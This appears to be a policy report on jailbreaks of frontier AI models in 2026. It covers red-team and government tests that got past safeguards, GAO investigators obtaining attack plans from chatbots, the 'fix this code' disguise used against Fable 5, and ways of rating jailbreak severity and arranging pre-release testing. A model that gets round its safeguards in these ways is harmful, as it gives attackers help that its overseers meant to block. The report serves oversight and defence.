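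The distinction came up soon after Fable 5's launch, when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that he had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, and that this does not switch off the classifiers, which run separately. That fairly describes the design, but testing is needed to show whether a single jailbreak can defeat every layer. Testers found one that got past all of OpenAI's layers, as described below.

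### Two worked examples

Both examples use invented numbers.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier blocks 99 percent of the harmful requests and 5 percent of the harmless ones. It therefore stops 990 harmful requests and misses 10, but it also blocks about 50,000 harmless ones. Because harmful requests are so rare, only about 1 in 51 blocked requests is harmful, so a block is weak evidence that a user is dishonest.

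Widening the safety margin might raise the catch rate to 99.9 percent and the share of harmless requests blocked to 10 percent. The classifier would then miss one harmful request instead of ten, but it would block another 50,000 harmless ones, or about 5,550 for each additional harmful request it stopped. That could be worthwhile if a single miss might shut down a hospital, but it would make little sense if an attacker could get the same answer from a free model.

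The other example is an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Retrying also weakens the protection that comes from an attack needing several steps. If an attack has five steps, each with a 1 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that all five succeed on the first try is 1 in 10 billion. But an attacker who can retry each step until it works needs only about 500 attempts on average.

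Monitoring accounts can limit repeated attempts to get past the safeguards. If the developer closes an account after ten failed attempts, the chance of success per account falls to about 10 percent, and an attacker who wants 100 attempts needs ten accounts. Each new account costs something and leaves traces. But closing accounts based only on the number of blocks would also punish honest users. At the 5 percent error rate, a hospital team that sends 200 harmless requests a day would reach ten blocks every day. Monitoring therefore has to consider what a user was trying to do as well as how often the classifier blocked their requests.

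Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can improve by learning from each refusal and gains nothing by repeating a failed trick. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian AI institute AI4I, reports tests of four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three other models judged each apparent success by majority vote. Fixed disguises almost never worked, but the strongest attack that adapted to the model's replies succeeded on 6.1 percent of requests to Fable 5 and 11.5 percent of those to Opus 4.8. These rates cover all ten categories, so they don't measure how well the cyber classifiers worked.

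### What government testers found

UK AISI has a red team, led by Xander Davies, that tries to get forbidden answers out of models before criminals do. The team may send a model thousands of automated prompts after it first refuses, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It measures how many hours it takes to develop a universal jailbreak, which is more informative than recording only that the model broke. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, though his team still broke every system it tested.

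He also found that a model's general capability had almost no relation to its resistance. Differences in capability scores explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance between models (R² = 0.097). Developers therefore can't expect safeguards to improve just because models become more capable, since resistance depends on how much engineering work a company puts into it.

In 2025 AISI and CAISI tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers and found universal jailbreaks, including some that disguised harmful text and one that an automated system had refined from a weaker attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company changed its safeguards in response. CAISI also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. In certain conditions,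 an attacker could use them to impersonate the user. The demonstrated attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

By January 2026 defenders seemed to be ahead. Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts against its newest defences had produced no universal jailbreak, though testers found narrower ones. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in February AISI published an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks, which AISI says works against the best-defended systems. It also reports that in April AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

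That jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but that AISI could not verify how well the final version, which was released to the public, held up.

Before releasing Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had its own red team, UK AISI and other outside testers attack the safeguards, and ran a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. The company also says it has worked with the US government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. On June 30 it wrote that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak of the model. But CNAS, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days.

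The two statements can both be true if AISI's jailbreak unblocked only some behaviours. Whether a jailbreak counts as "universal" also depends on the definition. CNAS, unlike Anthropic, uses the word for added text that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. An official who hears that a model has "no universal jailbreak" should ask which behaviours the testers tried to unblock and how many they unblocked.

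CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes. Its researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but the only source for this is Anthropic, which had good reason to repeat praise from the department that had ordered restrictions on its model. Without knowing how long the testers worked, what access they had and how often they succeeded, outsiders cannot tell how much better the new safeguards are than the old ones, or compare them with OpenAI's.

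The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July, were worse. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks kept working through long agentic tasks and did not appear to make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI says it reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's report of these failures is more credible than a claim of success would be, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own failures.

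In September Anthropic wrote only that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the model's successor. That statement could be true even if testers had found less serious jailbreaks.

A criminal group would probably need more hours than AISI reports to find the same jailbreak, because AISI's testers are specialists and, for GPT-5, they also had versions of the model that do not refuse. But once someone finds and shares the jailbreak, the next attacker needs only the time to copy it.

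### The GAO's covert test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested safeguards without telling the developers. Its investigators chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used chatbots in April 2026. They randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and two to a scenario about an attack on the electricity grid. GAO published the results in November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

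All four platforms at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account. Investigators still got past the safeguards on every platform with common bypass techniques, and obtained a plan in under 12 hours each time. The GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews, and judged them largely viable. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes Kevin Walsh of the GAO as telling his agency's interviewer that "these products are not fully in the control of the companies".

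One success is enough to prove that someone can bypass a safeguard, so the small number of trials in the GAO's tests doesn't weaken that conclusion. However, MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between platforms. The GAO also withheld which chatbot produced which plan, so readers can't rank the companies.

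The test showed that the safeguards failed, but it did not measure how much the chatbots would have helped an attacker. The investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate the three. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary web search. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the work. Some of the output was also wrong. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one plan gave a date on which no event was taking place, and others relied on inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers.

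The GAO's testing also raised doubts about monitoring. One company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but the GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. In either case, the investigators already had their plans, as an attacker would have.

The companies replied that they had since improved their safeguards. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers, but no independent party has verified this. Replaying old prompts is also an easy test, since a real attacker would adapt to the new model. Scripps News reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that Anthropic asked for more detail to reproduce the results. The GAO does not publish its prompts because others could copy them, so it is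 harder for outsiders to check its findings or the companies' fixes.

The GAO's evidence is indirect for an official dealing with a model that can hack, because its scenarios were physical attacks and it tested consumer versions from the spring of 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) identifies these as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Fable 5, which has much stricter cyber classifiers, came later. *A Weak First Lock* argues that a chatbot's safeguards are only the first of several defences, and that much depends on the others, most of which are unfinished. The hospital also depends on other defences, since its patches and network monitoring still have to work after a jailbreak succeeds.

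### What a failed search proves

Finding a universal jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail, but a search that finds none shows only that one team did not find one in the time and with the access it had, against the version of the safeguards it tested.

Anthropic's 198,000 attempts in January, none of which succeeded, show how little even a large search can rule out. Under the generous assumption that the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95 percent upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is about 1 in 66,000. At that rate, an attacker who made 50,000 automated attempts would succeed about half the time. The limit also applies only to attackers who use the testers' methods. AISI published its new method the following month, and no number of attempts with the old methods could have measured resistance to it.

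When testers fail to break a safeguard, the result is still useful evidence of how hard it is to break, though it doesn't show that nobody can. A safeguard that survives 1,700 hours of expert work is much better than one that falls in 10 minutes, because it stops attackers who lack skill, money or patience and gives monitoring more time to catch the rest.

### Whether a jailbreak-proof model is possible

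The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about whether Anthropic should have prevented all jailbreaks. A US official accused the company of having known a jailbreak could occur. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* replied that anyone who works closely with these models knows jailbreaks can occur, and that the useful questions are how serious a breach is and how quickly the developer responds. The article infers from officials' complaints that they may want "unhackable" models, but it doesn't cite a formal demand for them.

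CNAS gives the main technical reason such a demand could not be met. A safeguard is trained on examples to tell acceptable requests from dangerous ones. More examples make it more accurate but not perfect, and an attacker needs to find only one dangerous request that it misclassifies. The GAO, in an earlier briefing, also cites findings by NIST and others that no AI system can be fully secured. Anthropic compares jailbreaks with software vulnerabilities, which every program has, but concedes that software vulnerabilities are usually easier to find and fix than jailbreaks.

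The case that no model can be made robust is stronger in practice than in theory. None of the evidence proves this mathematically, and Anthropic says only "probably impossible", but Davies's team broke every system it tested, and AISI has since broken newer ones whose developers had spent heavily on defence. A company could block every request that resembles security work, but that would also block defensive uses, and an attacker could still disguise a request as something else. After jailbreak tests on three chatbots, analysts at the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, similarly judged with moderate confidence that developers are unlikely to make chatbots in general much safer while keeping them fully useful for legitimate work (*An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning*, 2026).

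This argument benefits developers, who can use it to excuse weak safeguards as well as good ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2023 that a jailbreak could one day be "life or death", and an official may reasonably conclude that a company that can't prevent jailbreaks should not release a model that dangerous. That is a reason not to release the model, but it doesn't make perfect robustness achievable. If the model is going to be public, officials can set requirements that testers can check: how many hours a skilled team with stated access needs to break the safeguards, how much a successful jailbreak unblocks, how soon monitoring detects it, and how quickly the developer fixes it and lets the testers try again.

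## Rating a reported jailbreak

Testers keep finding jailbreaks in leading models, so officials who oversee such a model should expect reports of them. For each report, an official has to decide whether the developer can fix the fault on its normal schedule or whether hospitals, banks and power companies are in danger now. Honest users may lose a useful tool if the official treats a trivial report as an emergency, and attackers gain time if the official treats a serious one as routine.

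Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026. The US government restricted the model, while Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. Anthropic later pointed out that the industry had no agreed scale for rating jailbreaks at the time.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with its Glasswing partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes, the first two for what the attacker gets and the other two for how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

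| Axis | What the assessor scores | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the same technique works on | One vulnerability | Many different ones |
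| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain depends on the quality of the output as well as its subject. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws in the hospital's website and only two are real, the attacker needs an expert to pick them out, so the gain is smaller. The scale also separates skill at hacking from skill at prompting. A jailbreak that is very hard to reproduce but greatly helps an expert hacker would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

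The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (None or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. The "Do Anything Now" prompt, CNAS's example of a universal jailbreak, was public and made the original ChatGPT answer almost any forbidden question. But it would rate CJS-0 today, because an attacker using it on a model that weak would learn nothing about hacking that better tools don't already offer.

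An assessor may raise the computed level but not lower it. Anthropic gives examples of reasons to raise it: the model has produced something dangerous in its own right, such as output that revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick fix; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when an attacker combines it with another that hasn't been fixed. The rule doesn't stop an assessor from scoring capability gain too low when computing the level.

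### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. After the flaw became public in December 2021, attackers could take over a vulnerable server by getting it to log a specially written line of text.

Anthropic imagines three jailbreaks that each get a model to find the Log4Shell flaw. The first two are set in December 2021, when no other tool can find it, so both jailbreaks are severe. The third uses a present-day model, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0. Because the level can change even when the model does the same thing, a CJS level, like any estimate of capability gain, needs a date and a note of the tools used for comparison.

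### The Amazon report

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, they had rephrased a red-teaming exercise as a repair job, and the prompt was reportedly just "fix this code". A repair request is a natural disguise because Anthropic wants Fable 5 to repair code, and a model has to find a flaw to repair it.

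Anthropic then tested weaker models. It reports that many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Kimi K2.7 is the most important comparison because an attacker can run it without classifiers. GPT-5.5 has its own safeguards, so an attacker might need to jailbreak it too.

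If these results are right, the capability gain is zero and the reported jailbreak gets a rating of CJS-0. The rating depends on that axis. A three-word prompt that works on several vulnerabilities, and that the press has since printed, would probably score high on the other three axes.

Anthropic ran the replication tests itself, and most of what is publicly known about the report comes from the company. While the order was still in force, more than 100 security experts and executives made the same claim about rival models in an open letter, according to The Decoder. Their agreement makes Anthropic's account more plausible, though a letter is weaker evidence than an independent test. A team with Amazon's prompt and the code could easily repeat the comparison, since the other models are readily available.

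Anthropic also understates the episode when it says the technique involved only routine defensive work. Anthropic itself classifies exploit development as high-risk dual use, a category it means to block. Defenders do use demonstrations that a flaw is real, and these are less dangerous than finished attack tools. Still, the case for calling the jailbreak minor rests on what the weaker models could do, not on the kind of work Fable 5 did.

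Anthropic says its improved classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in a very small fraction the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The announcement doesn't include the number of attempts behind this figure, or how well the classifier handles reworded versions of the prompt, which an attacker would try next. If the technique gave attackers nothing new, the classifier added little security, and honest users had more requests blocked needlessly. The classifier makes more sense as a way to reassure a government that had restricted the model.

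### How a cautious official might score it

A cautious official could accept all of Anthropic's results and still object to a CJS-0 rating. The tests show that weaker models can find the flaws Amazon happened to find, but not what the same prompt would do on code whose flaws only Fable 5 can find. If a classifier lets a search for flaws through because it looks like a repair job, it may do so whether the flaws are easy or hard to find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos-level models. That may well be true, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

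The table sets out both readings. The scores in the last column are a worst case, and nobody has published evidence for them.

| Axis | Flaws in the report only | If the prompt also works on hard flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero | At or near the maximum |
| Breadth | Not scored | High, because it works on many kinds of code |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | High, because the prompt is short and simple |
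| Discoverability | Not scored | High, because the press has described it |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4, or close to it |

The official can take the worse reading seriously even if it is unlikely, because each level is much more serious than the one below. Suppose each is five times as serious, so that Low counts as 1, Medium as 5, High as 25 and Critical as 125. A 10 percent chance that the jailbreak is really Critical then has an expected weight of 12.5, between Medium and High. A 1 percent chance has a weight of 1.25, about the same as Low.

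A fairly simple test could show which reading is right. Testers would take code with unpublished flaws of increasing difficulty and give it to Fable 5 with Amazon's prompt, to Mythos 5 and to the weaker models. If the jailbroken Fable 5 finds no more flaws than the weaker models do, the CJS-0 rating is right. If it finds about as many as Mythos 5, the official is facing an emergency. The uncertainty is a much better reason to run this test at once than to act for weeks as if the worst case were true.

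An official might also see the report as a sign that worse jailbreaks exist. How much it should change their mind depends on what they already believed. An official who thought Fable 5's safeguards were nearly unbreakable should now trust them much less, but one who knew that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak before the launch learns little from another, milder one.

Anthropic's reasons for raising a level all concern the jailbreak being assessed. Its list is open-ended, but adding a fear of undiscovered jailbreaks would be a mistake. That fear concerns the safeguards as a whole and should be addressed with another round of red-teaming. An official who includes it in the score will give identical jailbreaks different levels, and developers won't know which to fix first.

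### Problems with the scale

The people drafting the scale have an interest in the results. Techzine complains that Anthropic is trying to write the rulebook for the whole industry. Amazon's researchers reported the jailbreak, and the company is helping to draft the scale. Its cloud business, AWS, also sells access to Fable 5 and welcomed the model's return in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. A developer would generally like jailbreaks of its own products to score low, but it is also best placed to run the tests. Most of the four axes cover what an independent expert would probably want to know, but an official should have someone other than the developer score capability gain, or at least check the score.

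A jailbreak's capability gain is measured against a moving baseline, so it falls as rival models improve, even though nobody has become safer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the same attacks produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest of four frontier models and none in the two strongest. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which appears to describe the same research, adds that combinations of simple public techniques were enough. If attackers can easily jailbreak one strong model, a jailbreak of another strong model adds little, so one company's poor safeguards lower the severity rating of another's failures. Several developers could each point to the others and rate every jailbreak CJS-0, while hospitals faced attackers with expert help from all of the developers' models. Officials can therefore use a CJS level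 to judge how much fixing one jailbreak would achieve, but not how much danger the public is in.

Adding the scores can also hide an extreme value. Suppose a jailbreak scores 4 on capability gain and zero on everything else, because it produces an expert-level attack on a single vulnerability, is very hard to use and remains secret. Its total is the same as that of a jailbreak that scores 1 on each axis and gives attackers only a little help. If the single vulnerability is in software that every hospital runs, the first jailbreak is far more dangerous. An assessor can raise its level under the draft's rules, but has to notice the problem first.

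When the capability gain is close to zero, a small difference in test results can also change the level a lot. If the weaker models had needed many more attempts than Fable 5 to find Amazon's flaws, an assessor might have scored the gain as 1 instead of zero. The other three scores would then have counted, and the level could have risen from CJS-0 to a quite serious one. Disputes about a jailbreak will therefore tend to focus on whether its capability gain is exactly zero.

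Officials may also have evidence that they can't share. Suppose a trusted researcher has kept a jailbreak confidential, so it scores zero on discoverability, but an intelligence agency knows that a criminal group already has it. An official can raise the level, but without an explanation the developer can't tell whether the change reflects evidence or just worry. The official could name the axis and the new score without revealing the source, or show the evidence to developer employees with security clearance. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, but it can't promise that the government will share information in return.

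None of the four axes covers what the jailbroken model is connected to. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique alone. A jailbreak that does little in a chat window could do harm in an agent that can edit patients' records. An official would have to find out separately which organisations use the model in such agents.

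### How it compares with CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the established way to rate software flaws. It gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker can reach and exploit it and how much damage this does, and sorts the scores into bands from None to Critical. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS and interprets it as a sign that AI developers have reached a conclusion that vulnerability managers reached years ago.

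Log4Shell's CVSS base score was 10 in 2021 and is still 10, because the score describes the flaw, and an unpatched server is as easy to take over now as it was then. On the CJS scale, a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell has dropped from severe to CJS-0. CVSS users can adjust for current threats and for their own systems, but those adjustments stay separate from the base score. A CJS level combines the fixed and changing factors, so an official who sees only "CJS-0" can't tell a harmless jailbreak from one that would have been alarming a year earlier.

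Software flaws are also easier to score consistently than jailbreaks. Two laboratories can install the same version of a program and check whether an exploit works. A jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the developer can change the classifiers overnight. A useful jailbreak report therefore has to state the model, the date, the number of attempts and the number of successes.

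The history of CVSS is somewhat reassuring about who drafts the new scale. Hardware and software vendors developed CVSS, and many other organisations then adopted it, according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*. An international association of security response teams now maintains it. A scale started by companies with a stake in it can become a common standard, but it helps if control passes to a body that doesn't sell the products.

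### Revisions and rival proposals since July 2026

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" to the Forum's framework, but Tom's Hardware, which published the article, could not confirm whether Anthropic had helped to write the new one. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework until then. The largest US developers now have a common draft, but officials still have no agreed scale.

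The framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. It groups these scores into severity and likelihood, then combines the two into a rating from low to critical. A zero for capability gain means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools. The Forum stresses that such a jailbreak may still be harmful, and that developers should handle it through their usual policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's report would have gone to the developer's normal repair queue under this standard.

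Two changes to Anthropic's draft look useful. Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. If this means that a small gain limits the final rating, a jailbreak's rating could no longer rise several levels because its gain was 1 instead of 0. The top score for capability gain is also defined more clearly, as the jailbroken model performing about as well as one without safeguards. For Fable 5, testers could check this by giving the same tasks to Mythos 5. The definition would be misleading for a weak model, because removing all its safeguards might still give an attacker very little. Assessors would first have to compare such a model with existing tools.

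Companies could also use a common scale when they warn each other about jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's member companies agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. With a shared rating, a company that receives a warning could tell more quickly whether its staff need to act right away.

Other groups measure different things. 0DIN, which pays researchers for reporting flaws in AI models, uses a formula that weights the share of vendors affected at 25 percent, the share of models affected at 15 percent, the share of subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to at 30 percent, and the quality of the answers at 30 percent. In the example in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and averages 80 percent for quality scores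 6.95 out of 10.

The same formula would give a score of 6.65 to a jailbreak that worked perfectly on every subject but only on Fable 5, if Fable 5 were one of the ten models and Anthropic one of the five vendors. That jailbreak would give the public something close to Mythos 5, and officials would fear it more than almost any other. It would score lower than 0DIN's example because the formula has no term for capability gain. The 0DIN score is more useful for finding weaknesses that many developers share than for deciding whether one jailbreak is an emergency.

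*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the US government set the scale. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would be based on how the United States already classifies nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Developers would no longer control the definitions, but the levels would apply to models rather than to jailbreaks, so an official with a new jailbreak report would still need a way to rate it.

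CAISI, which has tested Fable 5's safeguards, would be an obvious choice to score jailbreaks independently. But unless it starts publishing its research again, other governments and outside researchers won't be able to use or check its ratings.

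## Arranging government tests before release

Governments can test a model before its release only if the developer hands it over early. No US federal law requires this, and the government has asked developers to volunteer. A June 2026 executive order set up a process for this, but officials have kept most details secret, so outsiders can't tell how many models have gone through it.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

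President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the process, in consultation with NIST and several White House officials. Section 3 describes five steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. A model that passes it is a covered frontier model.
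2. The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of CISA.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
4. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The terms must cover confidentiality, security, insider risk, intellectual property and how the government may use the model.
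5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access.

Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The 30 days are a maximum, not a waiting period, so a developer may launch before the testers have finished (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). But the clause limits only section 3, so agencies keep their powers under other laws. Ten days later, the US government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

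The wording does not fully settle whether the NSA director sets the threshold, decides whether a particular model crosses it, or does both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that nobody outside the agency could then catch its mistakes. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA probably knows more than any other US agency about how states attack networks. It also spies on foreign networks, so it may want to use such a model itself, which makes the terms on use important.

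The benchmark measures what a model can do, and section 3 doesn't mention testing safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a test of capability alone would give them the same result, although one was meant for the public and the other for vetted partners. The government's dispute with Anthropic later that month was about Fable 5's safeguards.

### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days for its review. Trump abandoned that draft in May, partly over concerns about the long review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*. Little else seems to have changed, as *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on May 22. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm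 BGR, calls the cut to 30 days a minor win for the technology industry but acknowledges that some might still object to the shorter period.

The period comes before release to trusted partners, not before release to the public. If a company plans to release a model to partners on September 1 and to the public on November 1, the government's 30 days would begin on August 2 at the earliest. Officials could ask to continue testing while the partners use the model, but the order doesn't provide for this.

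Thirty days is probably enough to measure capability if the testers have prepared. They need roughly 42 attempts with each model to distinguish a 30 percent success rate from a 60 percent one. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range lasted 42.6 hours, so 42 runs in sequence would take about 75 days, but running three copies of the range in parallel would cut that to about 25. Preparation takes much longer. AISI needed five months to build the range.

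Safeguard testing is harder to fit in before release. With GPT-5.5, AISI quickly found a universal jailbreak but could not verify the repaired version. A month gives testers time to find a flaw, but much less time to wait for a fix and attack the model again. A 90-day window would have allowed several rounds of fixes and retesting, but defenders would also have waited longer for the model.

### What the agencies delivered

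The framework was due within sixty days of June 2, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) gives the deadline as August 1. On Monday, August 3, a White House official said that the framework had been completed on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not reveal what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

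Officials briefed invited companies the next day. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished on September 10.

The contents are known only from people who attended or heard about the briefings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, they said that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that "state-of-the-art" had no clear definition. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9 lists questions that sources said were still open, including how a company should approach the government, who would review its model and which models were covered. One source said the government in effect expects companies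 to recognize when they are making a new frontier model.

If these accounts are right, the framework is narrower than the order, which mentions only a capability threshold. A relative standard such as "state-of-the-art" also stops applying to a model once better ones appear. Mythos Preview would presumably have met it in April, but a new model with the same abilities might not meet it in December, even though it could do as much damage to a hospital that hasn't patched its systems.

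The exclusion of open-weight models is a bigger gap. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. This is partly because nobody can recall the copies, which also makes testing before release more useful for an open-weight model than for one its developer can switch off. Officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. That could cover willing American developers, but it would do little about Chinese models such as Kimi K3, whose developers have no need to please the White House. US testers may be able to examine those models only after anyone can download them.

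### Who takes part

The government has apparently not published a list of participants or of covered frontier models, and company announcements and press reports are incomplete. In the table, "not named" means that the reports don't mention the company, but it may still have taken part. The CAISI agreements and the September accord are separate from the framework, and attending the briefing did not commit a company to join it.

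| Company | CAISI testing agreement | August 4 briefing | September 29 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| xAI | Yes | Not named | Signed |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | Not named | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | Not named | Not named | Signed |

Google's Gemini 4 Argon is the clearest public example of early access since August. On September 30, Google withheld the model from the public and released it to vetted cybersecurity experts. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* adds that Google would release the model more widely only after US agencies and a small group of partners had finished testing.

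Neither article says that the NSA had designated Argon a covered frontier model. Both describe the government and the partners as getting access at about the same time, whereas the order puts the government first. Google may have given officials an earlier look without announcing it. If it didn't, it followed the order's intent but didn't give the government access before the partners.

### How CAISI and UK AISI get access

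CAISI's testing agreements are older than the order. The centre signed the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements cover tests before and after release. Experts from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that testing can take place in classified settings.

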